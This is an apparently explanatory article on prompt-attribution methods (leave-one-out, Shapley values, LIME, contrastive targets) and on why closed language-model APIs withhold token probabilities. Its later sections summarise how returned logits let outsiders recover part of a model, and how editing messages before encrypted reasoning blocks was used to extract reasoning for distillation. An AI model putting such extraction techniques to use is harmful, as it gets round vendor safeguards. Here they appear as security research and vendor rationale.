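# Explaining closed language models when the API withholds token probabilities

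## How changes in token probabilities explain an output

A language model is a program that takes a prompt and produces words that are likely to come next. An attribution is one kind of explanation of that output. It scores each part of the prompt (a word, a sentence, a whole document) by how much that part made the output more or less likely. People use attributions to credit sources, to find text they can cut from a long prompt and to detect some attempts to poison an answer with planted text (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026, *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*).

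Many attribution methods change part of the prompt, run the model again and measure how much the probability of the output changes. Anyone who runs an open model, one with downloadable weights (the numbers the model learned in training), can read that probability directly. Closed models stay on the vendor's machines, and customers use them through an API, an interface for sending prompts and receiving text. These APIs return few or no probabilities. How much this limits an attribution method depends on how the method uses them.

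### From raw scores to log-probabilities

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. GPT-5's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, according to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a blog post on applying older explanation methods to language models. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of "So long and thanks for", where the next word might be "all" with probability .44, "the" with .33, "your" with .15 and "that" with .08. To generate text, the software picks a token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

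Classification can also be treated as next-word prediction. Stanford lecture slides give the example of classifying the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan" by writing a prompt that ends just before the answer, then checking whether "positive" or "negative" is the more likely next word.

The probabilities come out of a last conversion step. The network itself produces a raw score for each token, called a logit, which can be any real number. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

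$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Exponentiating the logits gives positive numbers, and dividing each by their sum over the vocabulary makes them add up to one. Every token has the same denominator, so it cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, and the ratio depends only on the difference between their logits. If the difference is 1, one token is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as the other.

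Most of the literature works with log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of probabilities (API documents call them logprobs). A token with probability 1 has log-probability 0, and less likely tokens have more negative values. In the example from *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, a model given "Is this the Krusty Krab?" assigns "No" a log-probability of about −1.02, which is a probability of 36%. Logarithms turn the product of several tokens' probabilities into a sum, which helps with answers longer than one token. They also measure proportional change, so a fall from .80 to .40 is the same size on the log scale as a fall from .02 to .01, though it is 40 times larger on the probability scale.

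### Removing parts of the prompt

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 explanation methods, including the best known, differ in only three choices: how to remove a part of the input, what to measure afterwards, and how to combine the measurements into a score for each part.

Each changed copy of the prompt is a perturbation. The simplest way to make one is to delete words, but deletion can leave text that nobody would write. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) use the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer". Changing "Palm" on its own would produce a Florida city that doesn't exist, so they treat the city name as one unit and replace it with "Seattle". The sentence stays natural, but the score now measures the effect of "Palm Coast" compared with "Seattle", which is slightly different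 from the effect of removing "Palm Coast". In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing a single replacement. They average over every token that could fill the gap, weighting each by the probability the model gives it based on the rest of the prompt. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider the choice of how to represent missing text often the most consequential one in the whole procedure, and a source of much of the disagreement between explanations.

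The value function, written $v(S)$, assigns a single number to each perturbation, where $S$ is the set of parts still present. Usually $v(S)$ is the probability or log-probability of a fixed piece of text, called the target. The target need not be what the model wrote. Captum, the software library that Miglani and colleagues extended, uses the model's most likely output as the target by default but accepts any other text.

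This approach requires a number that responds to small changes in the prompt, but not the model's weights or its gradients (the derivatives that show how the output responds to tiny changes inside the network). An example shows why the number is needed. Suppose a film review has three parts: A praises the acting, B complains about the plot and C gives the running time. The model must classify the review in one word. The table lists made-up probabilities of three possible answers for each combination of parts; tokens not listed share the remainder.

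| Parts present | "positive" | "negative" | "mixed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | .40 | .35 | .02 |
| A | .90 | .04 | .03 |
| B | .05 | .90 | .02 |
| C | .20 | .60 | .02 |
| A, B | .55 | .15 | .25 |
| A, C | .80 | .06 | .10 |
| B, C | .03 | .92 | .02 |
| A, B, C | .50 | .20 | .28 |

Given the whole review, the most likely answer is "positive", with a probability of .50. Removing the running time raises that probability to .55, so the running time counted slightly against "positive". The answer is "positive" in both cases, so an experimenter who saw only the answer would conclude that the running time had no effect.

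### Leave-one-out

The most direct way to combine the values is to remove each part once and record the drop. With $N$ for the full set of parts, the score of part $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

For the praise and the target "positive" this is .50 − .03 = +.47.

*Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applied this idea to sentiment classifiers, among other systems, and looked for words that hurt a decision as well as words that supported it. *AttriBoT* (2024) applies the formula to the documents in a language model's prompt, with the log-probability of the response as the value function. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses the same formula to distinguish answers drawn from the prompt from answers drawn from training. That method sets negative scores to zero before dividing up the credit, so the plot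 complaint, which lowers "positive" by .30, would count as having no influence. This may be reasonable for finding what supports an answer, but it's a poor way to find everything that influenced it.

Leave-one-out needs only one run for the full prompt and one more for each part, but that means thousands of runs when the prompt has thousands of parts. Liaw and colleagues proved that far fewer can suffice. If the value function meets a condition they define (roughly, that complicated interactions between many tokens fade quickly), the number of runs depends on the desired accuracy and not on the length of the prompt. But their algorithm differentiates through the model and partially suppresses tokens by adjusting attention scores. An API customer can do neither, and has to pay for a separate run for each removal.

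The more basic weakness is that leave-one-out can count the same effect twice when parts of the input work together. In the table, the probability of "mixed" is .03 with the praise alone, .02 with the complaint alone, and .25 with both. Taking either one out of the full review removes their combined effect, so leave-one-out gives the praise +.26 and the complaint +.18. With +.03 for the running time, the scores add up to .47, but the whole review raised the probability of "mixed" by only .26 over an empty one. Repetition causes the opposite error. If the review praised the acting twice in different words, removing either sentence might change nothing, and both would score zero.

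### Shapley values

Shapley values deal with this by measuring each part in every possible company. The idea comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made it a standard tool for explaining models under the name SHAP. With $n$ parts, the score of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

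The bracket is the change in value when we add part $i$ to a set $S$ that lacks it. If we add the parts to an empty prompt one at a time, in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are already there when we add part $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in value from adding $i$, taken over all such orders.

With three parts there are six orders. The praise arrives first in two of them, last in two, after the complaint alone in one and after the running time alone in one. The weights are therefore 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. For the target "positive", on the probability scale:

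- joining the empty review: .90 − .40 = .50, times 1/3, gives .1667
- joining B: .55 − .05 = .50, times 1/6, gives .0833
- joining C: .80 − .20 = .60, times 1/6, gives .1000
- joining B and C: .50 − .03 = .47, times 1/3, gives .1567

The total is +.507. The same arithmetic for the other parts, and for "mixed", gives the full-access results:

| Part | "positive", leave-one-out | "positive", Shapley | "mixed", leave-one-out | "mixed", Shapley |
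|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (praise) | +.470 | +.507 | +.260 | +.142 |
| B (complaint) | −.300 | −.303 | +.180 | +.097 |
| C (running time) | −.050 | −.103 | +.030 | +.022 |
| Sum before rounding | +.120 | +.100 | +.470 | +.260 |

Unlike the leave-one-out columns, the Shapley columns add up to the change between the empty review and the full one (.50 − .40 for "positive" and .28 − .02 for "mixed"). Lundberg and Lee proved that, among scores that add up in this way, Shapley values are the only ones that also give zero to absent parts and never shrink when a part's contribution grows. This is a strong argument for the formula, but it doesn't determine $v$, which the experimenter must still choose.

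For "positive", the two methods give the complaint nearly the same score, but their scores for the running time differ by a factor of two. The running time lowers the probability of "positive" most when it is added first, from .40 to .20, and leave-one-out doesn't include that comparison.

Real results can be harder to guess from reading the prompt. Miglani and colleagues showed a model four labeled example reviews, then had it classify the review "I really liked the movie, it had a captivating plot!" They treated each example as one part of the prompt and found that all four lowered the model's confidence in "Positive". The largest drop, −0.28, came from an enthusiastic review labeled "Positive".

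Exact Shapley values require many runs because they need $v$ for all $2^n$ combinations of parts, which is eight here and over a million for 20 parts. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 parts. Beyond that, people average over random orders of the parts, which gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts the minimum at a couple of hundred calls to the model for one explanation.

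### LIME

LIME also starts from many perturbations, but fits a linear model to the results. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for classifiers of any kind. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) describes the procedure for text. The software makes about a thousand copies of the document, deletes a random number of randomly chosen words from each, and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear regression of the predictions on the presence or absence of each word.

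Write $z$ for a list of ones and zeros marking which parts a perturbation keeps. LIME approximates the value function by $g(z) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i z_i$ and chooses the coefficients to minimise

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big[v(z) - g(z)\big]^2$$

where the weight $\pi(z)$ shrinks as the perturbation gets further from the original prompt. Ribeiro and colleagues use $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, with $D$ a distance between the two texts and $\sigma$ a width that the user sets. They also cap the number of words with nonzero coefficients, to keep the explanation readable. The coefficients $w_i$ are the attribution.

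Fitting the line to all eight reviews with equal weights (a simplification) gives coefficients for "positive" of about +.52 for the praise, −.29 for the complaint and −.09 for the running time, which are close to the Shapley values. The line fits decently, except that it predicts a probability of −.02 for the review without praise, where the table has .03. The fit for "mixed" is worse, with predictions of .10 for praise alone, where the table has .03, and .23 for the full review, where the table has .28, because a sum of separate effects cannot express "only when both are there". Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist where a model is strongly nonlinear even close to the prompt.

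Lundberg and Lee showed that one set of weights makes the regression return the Shapley values exactly, which explains the resemblance. When the review has three parts, those weights are equal for the six partial reviews and force the line to pass through the empty review and the full one.

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and LIME differ in which perturbations they use and how they weigh them, but all three require only the values $v(S)$ from the model.

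### Explaining a word the model did not choose

The model answered "positive", but a reader may still want to know why it didn't answer "mixed". *Why this and not that?* (2025) describes questions of the form "Why P, but not Q?" as very common in practice when an expected outcome did not occur. A taxonomy of explanations for doctors, in *Semantically enabling clinical decision support recommendations*, includes the question of why the system chose option A over option B, which the doctor typically chooses. A list of the symptoms that favour the system's diagnosis doesn't answer this question, since the same symptoms may favour the doctor's diagnosis just as much.

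One response is to make the unchosen word the target and compute its attribution separately, as in the "mixed" columns above. They show that the praise and the complaint both pushed towards "mixed", although they pulled in opposite directions on "positive". The other response puts the comparison into the value function. The contrastive target for a word $a$ against a word $b$ is

$$v(S) = \log p(a \mid S) - \log p(b \mid S)$$

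where $p(a \mid S)$ is the probability of $a$ when only the parts in $S$ are present. By the cancellation in the softmax, this is just the gap between the two logits. Positive scores favour $a$ and negative scores favour $b$.

For "positive" against "mixed", the contrastive Shapley values are +0.13 for the praise, −1.94 for the complaint and −0.61 for the running time. The praise is by far the largest influence on "positive", but its contrastive value is small because it raises both answers by similar amounts on the log scale, 1.84 for "positive" and 1.70 for "mixed". The complaint has the largest effect on the choice between the two answers. The explanation of why the model said "positive" therefore differs, as it should, from the explanation of why it didn't say "mixed".

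*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) applied this approach to language models. When GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", ordinary methods often highlight the preceding word, "from", which explains little beyond why a verb in "-ing" comes next. Asking why "barking" rather than "crying" highlights "dog", and asking why "barking" rather than "walking" highlights "stop". Yin and Neubig also tested the method on pairs of sentences where grammar dictates which earlier word should matter, such as the noun that a pronoun must match. Contrastive scores identified that word more reliably than ordinary scores, which sometimes did no better than random numbers. In a further study, people who saw contrastive explanations became better at guessing which of two words the model had given a higher probability.

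That evidence comes from short sentences with an obvious alternative. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, tried to explain real mistakes on benchmarks of mathematics, coding, instruction-following and long agent tasks, contrasting the first wrong token with a better one. They required that swapping in the better token actually put the model back on a correct path, and that the model had clearly preferred the wrong one. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, yielded such a pair. Where a pair existed, the attributions were informative in some cases and not in others. The choice of $b$ is easy for a one-word verdict and can be the hardest part of the job elsewhere. (Their method also works inside the network, so it isn't an option for closed models in any case.)

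A contrastive target also requires more from an API than an ordinary target does. The API must return the probabilities of both words under every perturbation, and $b$ is usually a word that the model did not pick.

### Three levels of access

With an open model, anyone can fill in the whole table of eight reviews and compute everything above. Some APIs return only a top-k list, meaning the $k$ most likely tokens at a position with their log-probabilities. The table then has blanks for tokens outside the list, so "mixed" at .02 is much more likely to be missing than "positive" at .50. Other APIs return only the answer. If the model always outputs its most likely token, the table shrinks to one word per row: "negative" for the three reviews that contain the complaint, the running time or both, but not the praise, and "positive" for the other five. LIME can still use this table, since Ribeiro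 and colleagues allow the value to be a yes-or-no indicator instead of a probability. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* predicts that the result will be much rougher, especially for a token other than the top one. LIME has nothing to fit for "mixed", which is not the answer in any of the eight rows.

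## What closed APIs return and why they withhold the rest

Two of the strongest closed models of late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, return no token probabilities. Some cheaper or older models from OpenAI and Google still return probabilities for the top-k tokens, usually up to 20 per position. The vendors mostly don't explain the difference, so much of the discussion about their reasons is guesswork.

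### The settings an explanation depends on

A customer who gets no log-probabilities can still learn something by controlling how the model picks its words. The most common control is temperature, a number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_T(t) = \frac{e^{z_t/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model samples from its ordinary probabilities, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences between them. For the full film review, "positive", "mixed" and "negative" have probabilities .50, .28 and .20. At a temperature of 0.5 these become about .68, .21 and .11, and near 0 the model answers "positive" almost every time. If the vendor fixes the temperature at 1, more than a quarter of the answers will be "mixed", so a single answer doesn't reveal which word is most probable.

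Logit bias adds a chosen number to a token's logit. Adding 1 to the logit of "mixed" multiplies its probability relative to "positive" by about 2.7, which would make "mixed" roughly 1.5 times as likely as "positive". This can move an unlisted word onto the list of tokens the API returns.

Prefill means supplying the start of the model's answer so that the model continues from there. If the prefill is "The verdict is", the next token should be the verdict. Hidden reasoning is text that a model generates before its answer and that the API does not show in full. This reasoning may determine the answer before the visible text begins.

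The table shows what the vendors offered by early December 2026. A dash means the row's source documents don't address the setting for that model.

| Model | Log-probabilities | Largest k | Logit bias | Temperature | Prefill | Reasoning before the answer | As of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | none | none | — | fixed | no | always | Sept 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | none | none | — | fixed | no | always | Oct 2026 |
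| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | only with reasoning off | 20 | −100 to 100 in the general reference | 0 to 2, only with reasoning off | no | optional | Oct 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | none | none | none | fixed | rejected | always | Nov 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | none | none | none | fixed | rejected | on by default | Oct 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 20 | — | — | — | — | July 2025 |
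| Gemini 3.X models | none | none | — | — | — | — | Aug 2026 |

### OpenAI: probabilities only without reasoning

According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its text interfaces, customers can request up to 20 tokens per position, though they may receive fewer, and can bias any token's logit. But OpenAI adds that support differs between models, particularly among newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering.

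For the GPT-6 models, access to log-probabilities depends largely on reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have that option, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't, so neither can return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms this for GPT-6 Astra in the entry for its release on 3 September. The 17 November entry for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol doesn't mention log-probabilities.

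Small upgrades can therefore remove access to token probabilities. GPT-6 Sol came out on 22 September, and GPT-6.1 Sol followed a week later at the same standard price for input and output. A developer who had built an explanation tool on the first could not move it to the second. Staying with a model that can switch reasoning off also has a drawback, because the attribution describes how that model answers without reasoning. It may be a poor guide to the same model with reasoning on, and a worse one to GPT-6 Astra.

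APIs also don't always return as many log-probabilities as their documentation allows. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the log-probability of the chosen token. GPT-5.1 also returned lists of up to five tokens, but requests for two or more from the other three failed with a server error. Another participant later got 20 tokens from GPT-5.4, but requests to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still failed. The original GPT-5 returned only a message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities.

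For the film review, an API that returned only the chosen token's log-probability would let us recover the .50 probability of "positive" for the full text. Without the praise, the model answers "negative", so the API wouldn't return the .03 probability of "positive". We therefore couldn't compute even the leave-one-out score of the praise, which requires both probabilities.

### A service that sells probabilities for yes-or-no questions

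OpenAI does offer a different kind of probability for a narrower purpose. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the 22 October general release of a service built on GPT-6 Luna for questions with a limited set of answers. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the service can estimate the probability that a condition is true, pick one of several developer-defined options, or rate an input on a scale. One request can contain up to 400 questions.

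This would fill every row of the film-review table, including the rows for "mixed". An experimenter could send each of the eight versions of the review with three questions: is the verdict positive, is it negative, and is it mixed? No verdict would be missing because it ranked too low for a top-k list. The cost would be small, since *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0* (Willison, 2026) gives the price as 10 cents per million input tokens, with no charge for output.

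But the numbers are estimates of how likely a statement about the review is to be true, whereas the table contains the probabilities that a model writes particular words. The three estimates needn't add up to one, since a review can reasonably count as both positive and mixed. An attribution computed from them explains GPT-6 Luna's judgement in this service, and a separate test would be needed to show that another model's verdicts depend on the same parts of the review.

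The service can also return a probability of exactly zero, which has no logarithm. When Willison asked whether a photograph of two pelicans contained any mammals, it sensibly returned 0.0. A contrastive target would need to replace that zero with an arbitrary minimum value, and the choice of minimum could determine the size of the attribution.

### Google: introduced, then withdrawn

Google has been less consistent. Before it officially introduced the feature, a user in the forum thread *Get logprobs at output token level* made three requests with log-probabilities on a Gemini 1.5 model before reaching a daily limit, fewer than the eight that even the small film review needs.

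Google officially introduced log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for running models. Developers could now see the log-probability of the chosen token and those of 1 to 20 top alternatives (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In Dong's example, the model classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." The illustrative output gives log-probabilities of −0.0214 for "Neutral" (about 97.9%), −4.8219 for "Positive" (0.8%) and −5.6293 for "Negative" (0.4%). An attribution could use all three values, including those for the two answers the model did not choose.

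Dong suggested that companies could also use token probabilities to send a case to a human when the top two answers are close, accept only classifications above a confidence threshold, or check whether a retrieved document makes the model more confident in its answer. The last use is close to leave-one-out, since it compares the model's confidence with and without part of the prompt.

Then the newer models lost the feature. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reported that preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had returned log-probabilities until that day but now rejected requests for them. Another participant said that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too. That seems to have been temporary or limited to some users, because J_Kvt later found, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that the feature worked on Gemini 2.5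 Flash but failed on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash.

J_Kvt asked Google whether this was a bug or deliberate, and whether the feature would return. Google replied in August 2026 that the behaviour was "WAI" (working as intended) and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The reply gave no reason and didn't cover models after the 3.X series.

Changes to Google's software have also caused problems for developers. *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* reports that the logprobs fields were missing from a newer interface. *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describes almost a year of intermittent access across Google's two APIs.

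These are individual complaints, but they point to a difficulty for anyone who wants to publish an explanation. A Shapley estimate can take hundreds of calls, which must all go to the same model under the same conditions. If access ends before the last call, the values already collected may be useless, and if it ends afterwards, nobody else can check the result.

### Anthropic: text only, with fewer controls

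Anthropic's main interface, documented in *Create a Message*, has no setting for log-probabilities. Its top-k setting limits sampling to the model's $k$ most likely tokens and does not return a top-k list of log-probabilities.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities and logit bias without raising an error, and always leaves the log-probability field in the response empty, so developers who reuse code written for OpenAI may not notice that these features are missing. A program that takes an empty list to mean "the word was not among the top 20" would misinterpret every response.

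Anthropic has removed other controls from newer Claude models. Through the compatibility layer, Claude 4.7 and later models return an error for any temperature below 1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all sampling settings and says a request with a prefilled answer returns an error. Both models always reason before they answer. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe similar restrictions for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from October, so, unlike at OpenAI, choosing a smaller model doesn't restore access.

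The customer can't read the reasoning in full either. Claude returns it in encrypted "thinking blocks", which the customer sends back with the next message so the model can continue from them. Claude Haiku 5.5 returns no readable version by default, but a customer can request a summary.

Since late August 2026, Anthropic's API has also rejected requests that return these blocks after the customer has edited a message that came before them. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2, but only to new accounts on several slightly older models.

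The rule happens to block a simple way to test how much an early message influenced the final answer of a long conversation. A researcher would delete that message, hold everything after it fixed and run the last step again. Anthropic allows this only if the researcher also drops the affected reasoning, so the test changes two things at once. Explaining the answer to a single prompt avoids this problem because there is no earlier reasoning to send back.

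### Smaller vendors and open models

Other vendors' APIs differed widely in 2025. DeepSeek's ordinary chat model returned log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens per position, but its reasoning model returned an error when a customer requested them. DeepSeek did show the reasoning text, and offered a form of prefill in a test version. xAI's API reference allowed log-probabilities for up to eight tokens and marked logit bias as unsupported. Mistral let customers prefill an answer but offered no log-probabilities.

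Anyone who downloads and runs an open-weight model avoids these problems and can read every token's logit, even at positions in text they wrote themselves.

Renting the same open model from a hosting company doesn't guarantee access to log-probabilities. OpenRouter is a marketplace that forwards requests to many hosts of open and closed models. In December 2025, only 23% of its reachable endpoints returned log-probabilities, where an endpoint is one model at one host. Hosts decide which functions to support, so a customer has to test the endpoint as well as choose the model.

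### What returned probabilities leak

The vendor documents above give no reason for withholding log-probabilities. OpenAI's error message links the refusal to reasoning models but doesn't explain why log-probabilities are unavailable for them. The best-documented security reason comes from research published in 2024.

In its last step, a language model multiplies an internal list of numbers, its hidden state, by a large matrix to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary. The hidden state typically has thousands of entries and the vocabulary can have hundreds of thousands, so the logits can't vary independently.

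For example, a model might have a vocabulary of three words and a hidden state of two numbers. Each set of three logits is then a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points the model can produce lie on one plane. The tilt of that plane depends only on the matrix. Someone who collects enough outputs can find the plane and so learn something about the matrix without seeing it.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this works on commercial systems. They spent less than $20 to recover the last-layer matrix of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, apart from an ambiguity that doesn't affect the outputs. They also found the length of GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state and estimated that recovering that model's last-layer matrix would cost less than $2,000.

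Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) used the same structure in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* to estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo's hidden state has about 4,096 dimensions.

The attack steals only the last matrix, which is one layer of many and not enough to run a copy of the model. But vendors treat such details as trade secrets, and OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. One of the paper's suggested defences was to allow log-probabilities or logit bias in a request, but not both. This makes explanation harder, because the combination is most useful for words outside the top-k list.

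The leak can also help customers. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that the same structure works as a signature, which lets outsiders detect when a vendor has quietly changed a model. That would help someone partway through several hundred calls for one attribution. They suggested that vendors might see the signature as a feature that supports accountability.

Leakage probably doesn't fully explain what vendors withhold in 2026. They can make the attack much harder by restricting logit bias while still returning short lists. Google introduced its lists of up to 20 tokens more than a year after the research appeared, so it evidently considered the risk manageable then.

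### Distillation and other possible reasons

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. Vendors worry that a competitor could use it to copy abilities that were expensive to develop. Anthropic says it encrypts Claude's reasoning and rejects edited conversations for this reason. Otherwise, a user could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by changing what came before a thinking block. Anthropic says this technique is common in large campaigns that use thousands of fake accounts, and that models trained this way can gain abilities without the original's safeguards.

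That is a stated reason for hiding the reasoning. It plausibly applies to log-probabilities too, but this is an inference. Probabilities contain more information than the text alone. For the full film review, an API that returns only text gives the word "positive", while a top-k list also shows that "mixed" had a probability of .28. With only the text, a competitor would need roughly 220 sampled answers to estimate that probability with a standard error of .03. A student model trained on the full list could learn from one call what would otherwise take hundreds.

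The pattern at OpenAI fits this account reasonably well. GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the September release, returns no log-probabilities, while the cheap GPT-6 Luna can return lists of them. A competitor gains less from copying the weaker model. However, hiding log-probabilities makes distillation less efficient but doesn't prevent it. Anyone can train on ordinary text, and Anthropic's description of the campaigns emphasises reasoning.

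A more innocent explanation is that log-probabilities are less meaningful for reasoning models, because the probability of an answer token depends on the particular reasoning before it, which the customer can't fully see. A vendor might prefer to return nothing rather than a number that customers will misread as the model's overall confidence. OpenAI's rule, which makes the feature depend on reasoning effort, looks like this kind of decision. But Google offered log-probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason before it answers, so reasoning doesn't make the feature technically impossible.

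Cost and engineering effort may matter as well. The server errors at OpenAI look more like neglect than a security policy, and Google may have set its daily limit on Gemini 1.5 to save computing power or to slow extraction. The evidence doesn't show how much each reason matters, and the answer may differ between companies.

### Should auditors get more?

A company can have good reasons to hide probabilities from anonymous customers and still show them to auditors. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known argument for giving auditors deeper access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. White-box access includes the weights, internal activations and gradients. The paper lists probabilities as an example of "grey-box" access, which falls between the two.

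"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that an auditor with only black-box access can miss failures that someone with internal access would find. Gradients, for example, make it much easier to search for inputs that cause harmful behaviour, and fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model doesn't normally show. The paper also describes black-box methods of explaining a model's decisions as unreliable, which is directly relevant to attributions computed through an API. It concludes that audit reports should at least state what access the auditors had.

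The main objection to giving auditors more access is security. Every additional person with access to the weights is another way for them to leak, and an auditor may protect them less well than the developer does. Casper and colleagues replied that auditors could work on the company's premises, or run their analyses through a special API that never releases the weights. Token probabilities are even easier to share safely, because a vetted auditor with a limited number of calls could compute attributions while learning little about the model's last layer.

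Another reply is that outside testers already find serious problems without looking inside. For example, in 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) discovered two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. Limited access can therefore be enough to find failures, but it doesn't help much in working out which part of a prompt caused a particular answer, where the lack of probabilities is a direct obstacle.

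Government testers get more access than ordinary customers. OpenAI said in September 2025 that it had given the UK AI Security Institute versions of its systems with some safeguards removed, along with the reasoning of its internal safety monitor. Anthropic said the same month that it had given British and American testers the scores of its safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen for dangerous content. Measuring how these scores change with the prompt can help explain a classifier's decision, but not the main model's choice of words. Neither company listed token probabilities among what it had provided.

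The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) comes closer. This voluntary code helps companies show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to give the teams evaluating those models adequate access, which may include logits, activations and gradients where appropriate. Logits are enough to calculate every token probability, so the code covers what an attribution needs. But the words "where appropriate" are open to broad interpretation, and the teams can be the company's own employees.

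The code calls for independent evaluators to have free access, after a model's release, to its most capable version, its reasoning text, and a version with the fewest safeguards, but doesn't name logits in that list. The AI Act allows the European Commission to request access to a model through an API or other technical means, including source code. This power is broad enough to include token probabilities, but it belongs to the regulator. Neither text gives a researcher or customer who wants to explain a closed model's answer a right to token probabilities.

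## Scoring a fixed answer under a changed prompt

An attribution needs the log-probability of the original answer under a changed prompt. When a chat API returns log-probabilities, they are for the text the model has just written, and the changed prompt might lead it to write something else. Fixed-answer scoring gets the log-probability of the original answer without having the model write a new one. Anyone can do this with an open model. OpenAI's API once offered it too, but it has almost disappeared from closed models.

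### The probability of a whole answer

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer $y$, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. The formula is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any text, including text the model would almost never write.

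A researcher can score a fixed answer $y$ with an open model in one pass by appending $y$ to the prompt $x$ and running the model over the whole text. At every position the model computes logits for the next token, so the last position of the prompt gives $p(y_1 \mid x)$, the first token of the answer gives $p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$, and so on. The software looks up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens and adds them.

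Suppose the film review prompt also asks for a second word, "sure" or "unsure", and each word is one token. Given the full review, the model answers "positive unsure". The first-word probabilities below come from the earlier table, and the others are made up.

| | Full review | Without the praise |
|---|---|---|
| "positive" as the first word | .50 | .03 |
| "unsure" after "positive" | .70 | .90 |
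| "positive unsure" | .35 | .027 |
| Log-probability of "positive unsure" | −1.05 | −3.61 |

The leave-one-out score of the praise is therefore −1.05 + 3.61 = +2.56. The chain rule splits this score into +2.81 for "positive" and −0.25 for "unsure". The score for "unsure" is negative because a review without the praise gives less support for "positive", so the model is more likely to follow that word with "unsure".

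Such a split can reveal effects that cancel out in the total. In the example about Dave from Palm Coast, Miglani and colleagues scored the fixed continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The city's Shapley values were +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. These add up to −0.07, so a single score for all three hobbies would have made the city look irrelevant. The split also leaves more scores to read. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* counts 48 for a prompt of eight parts and an answer of six tokens.

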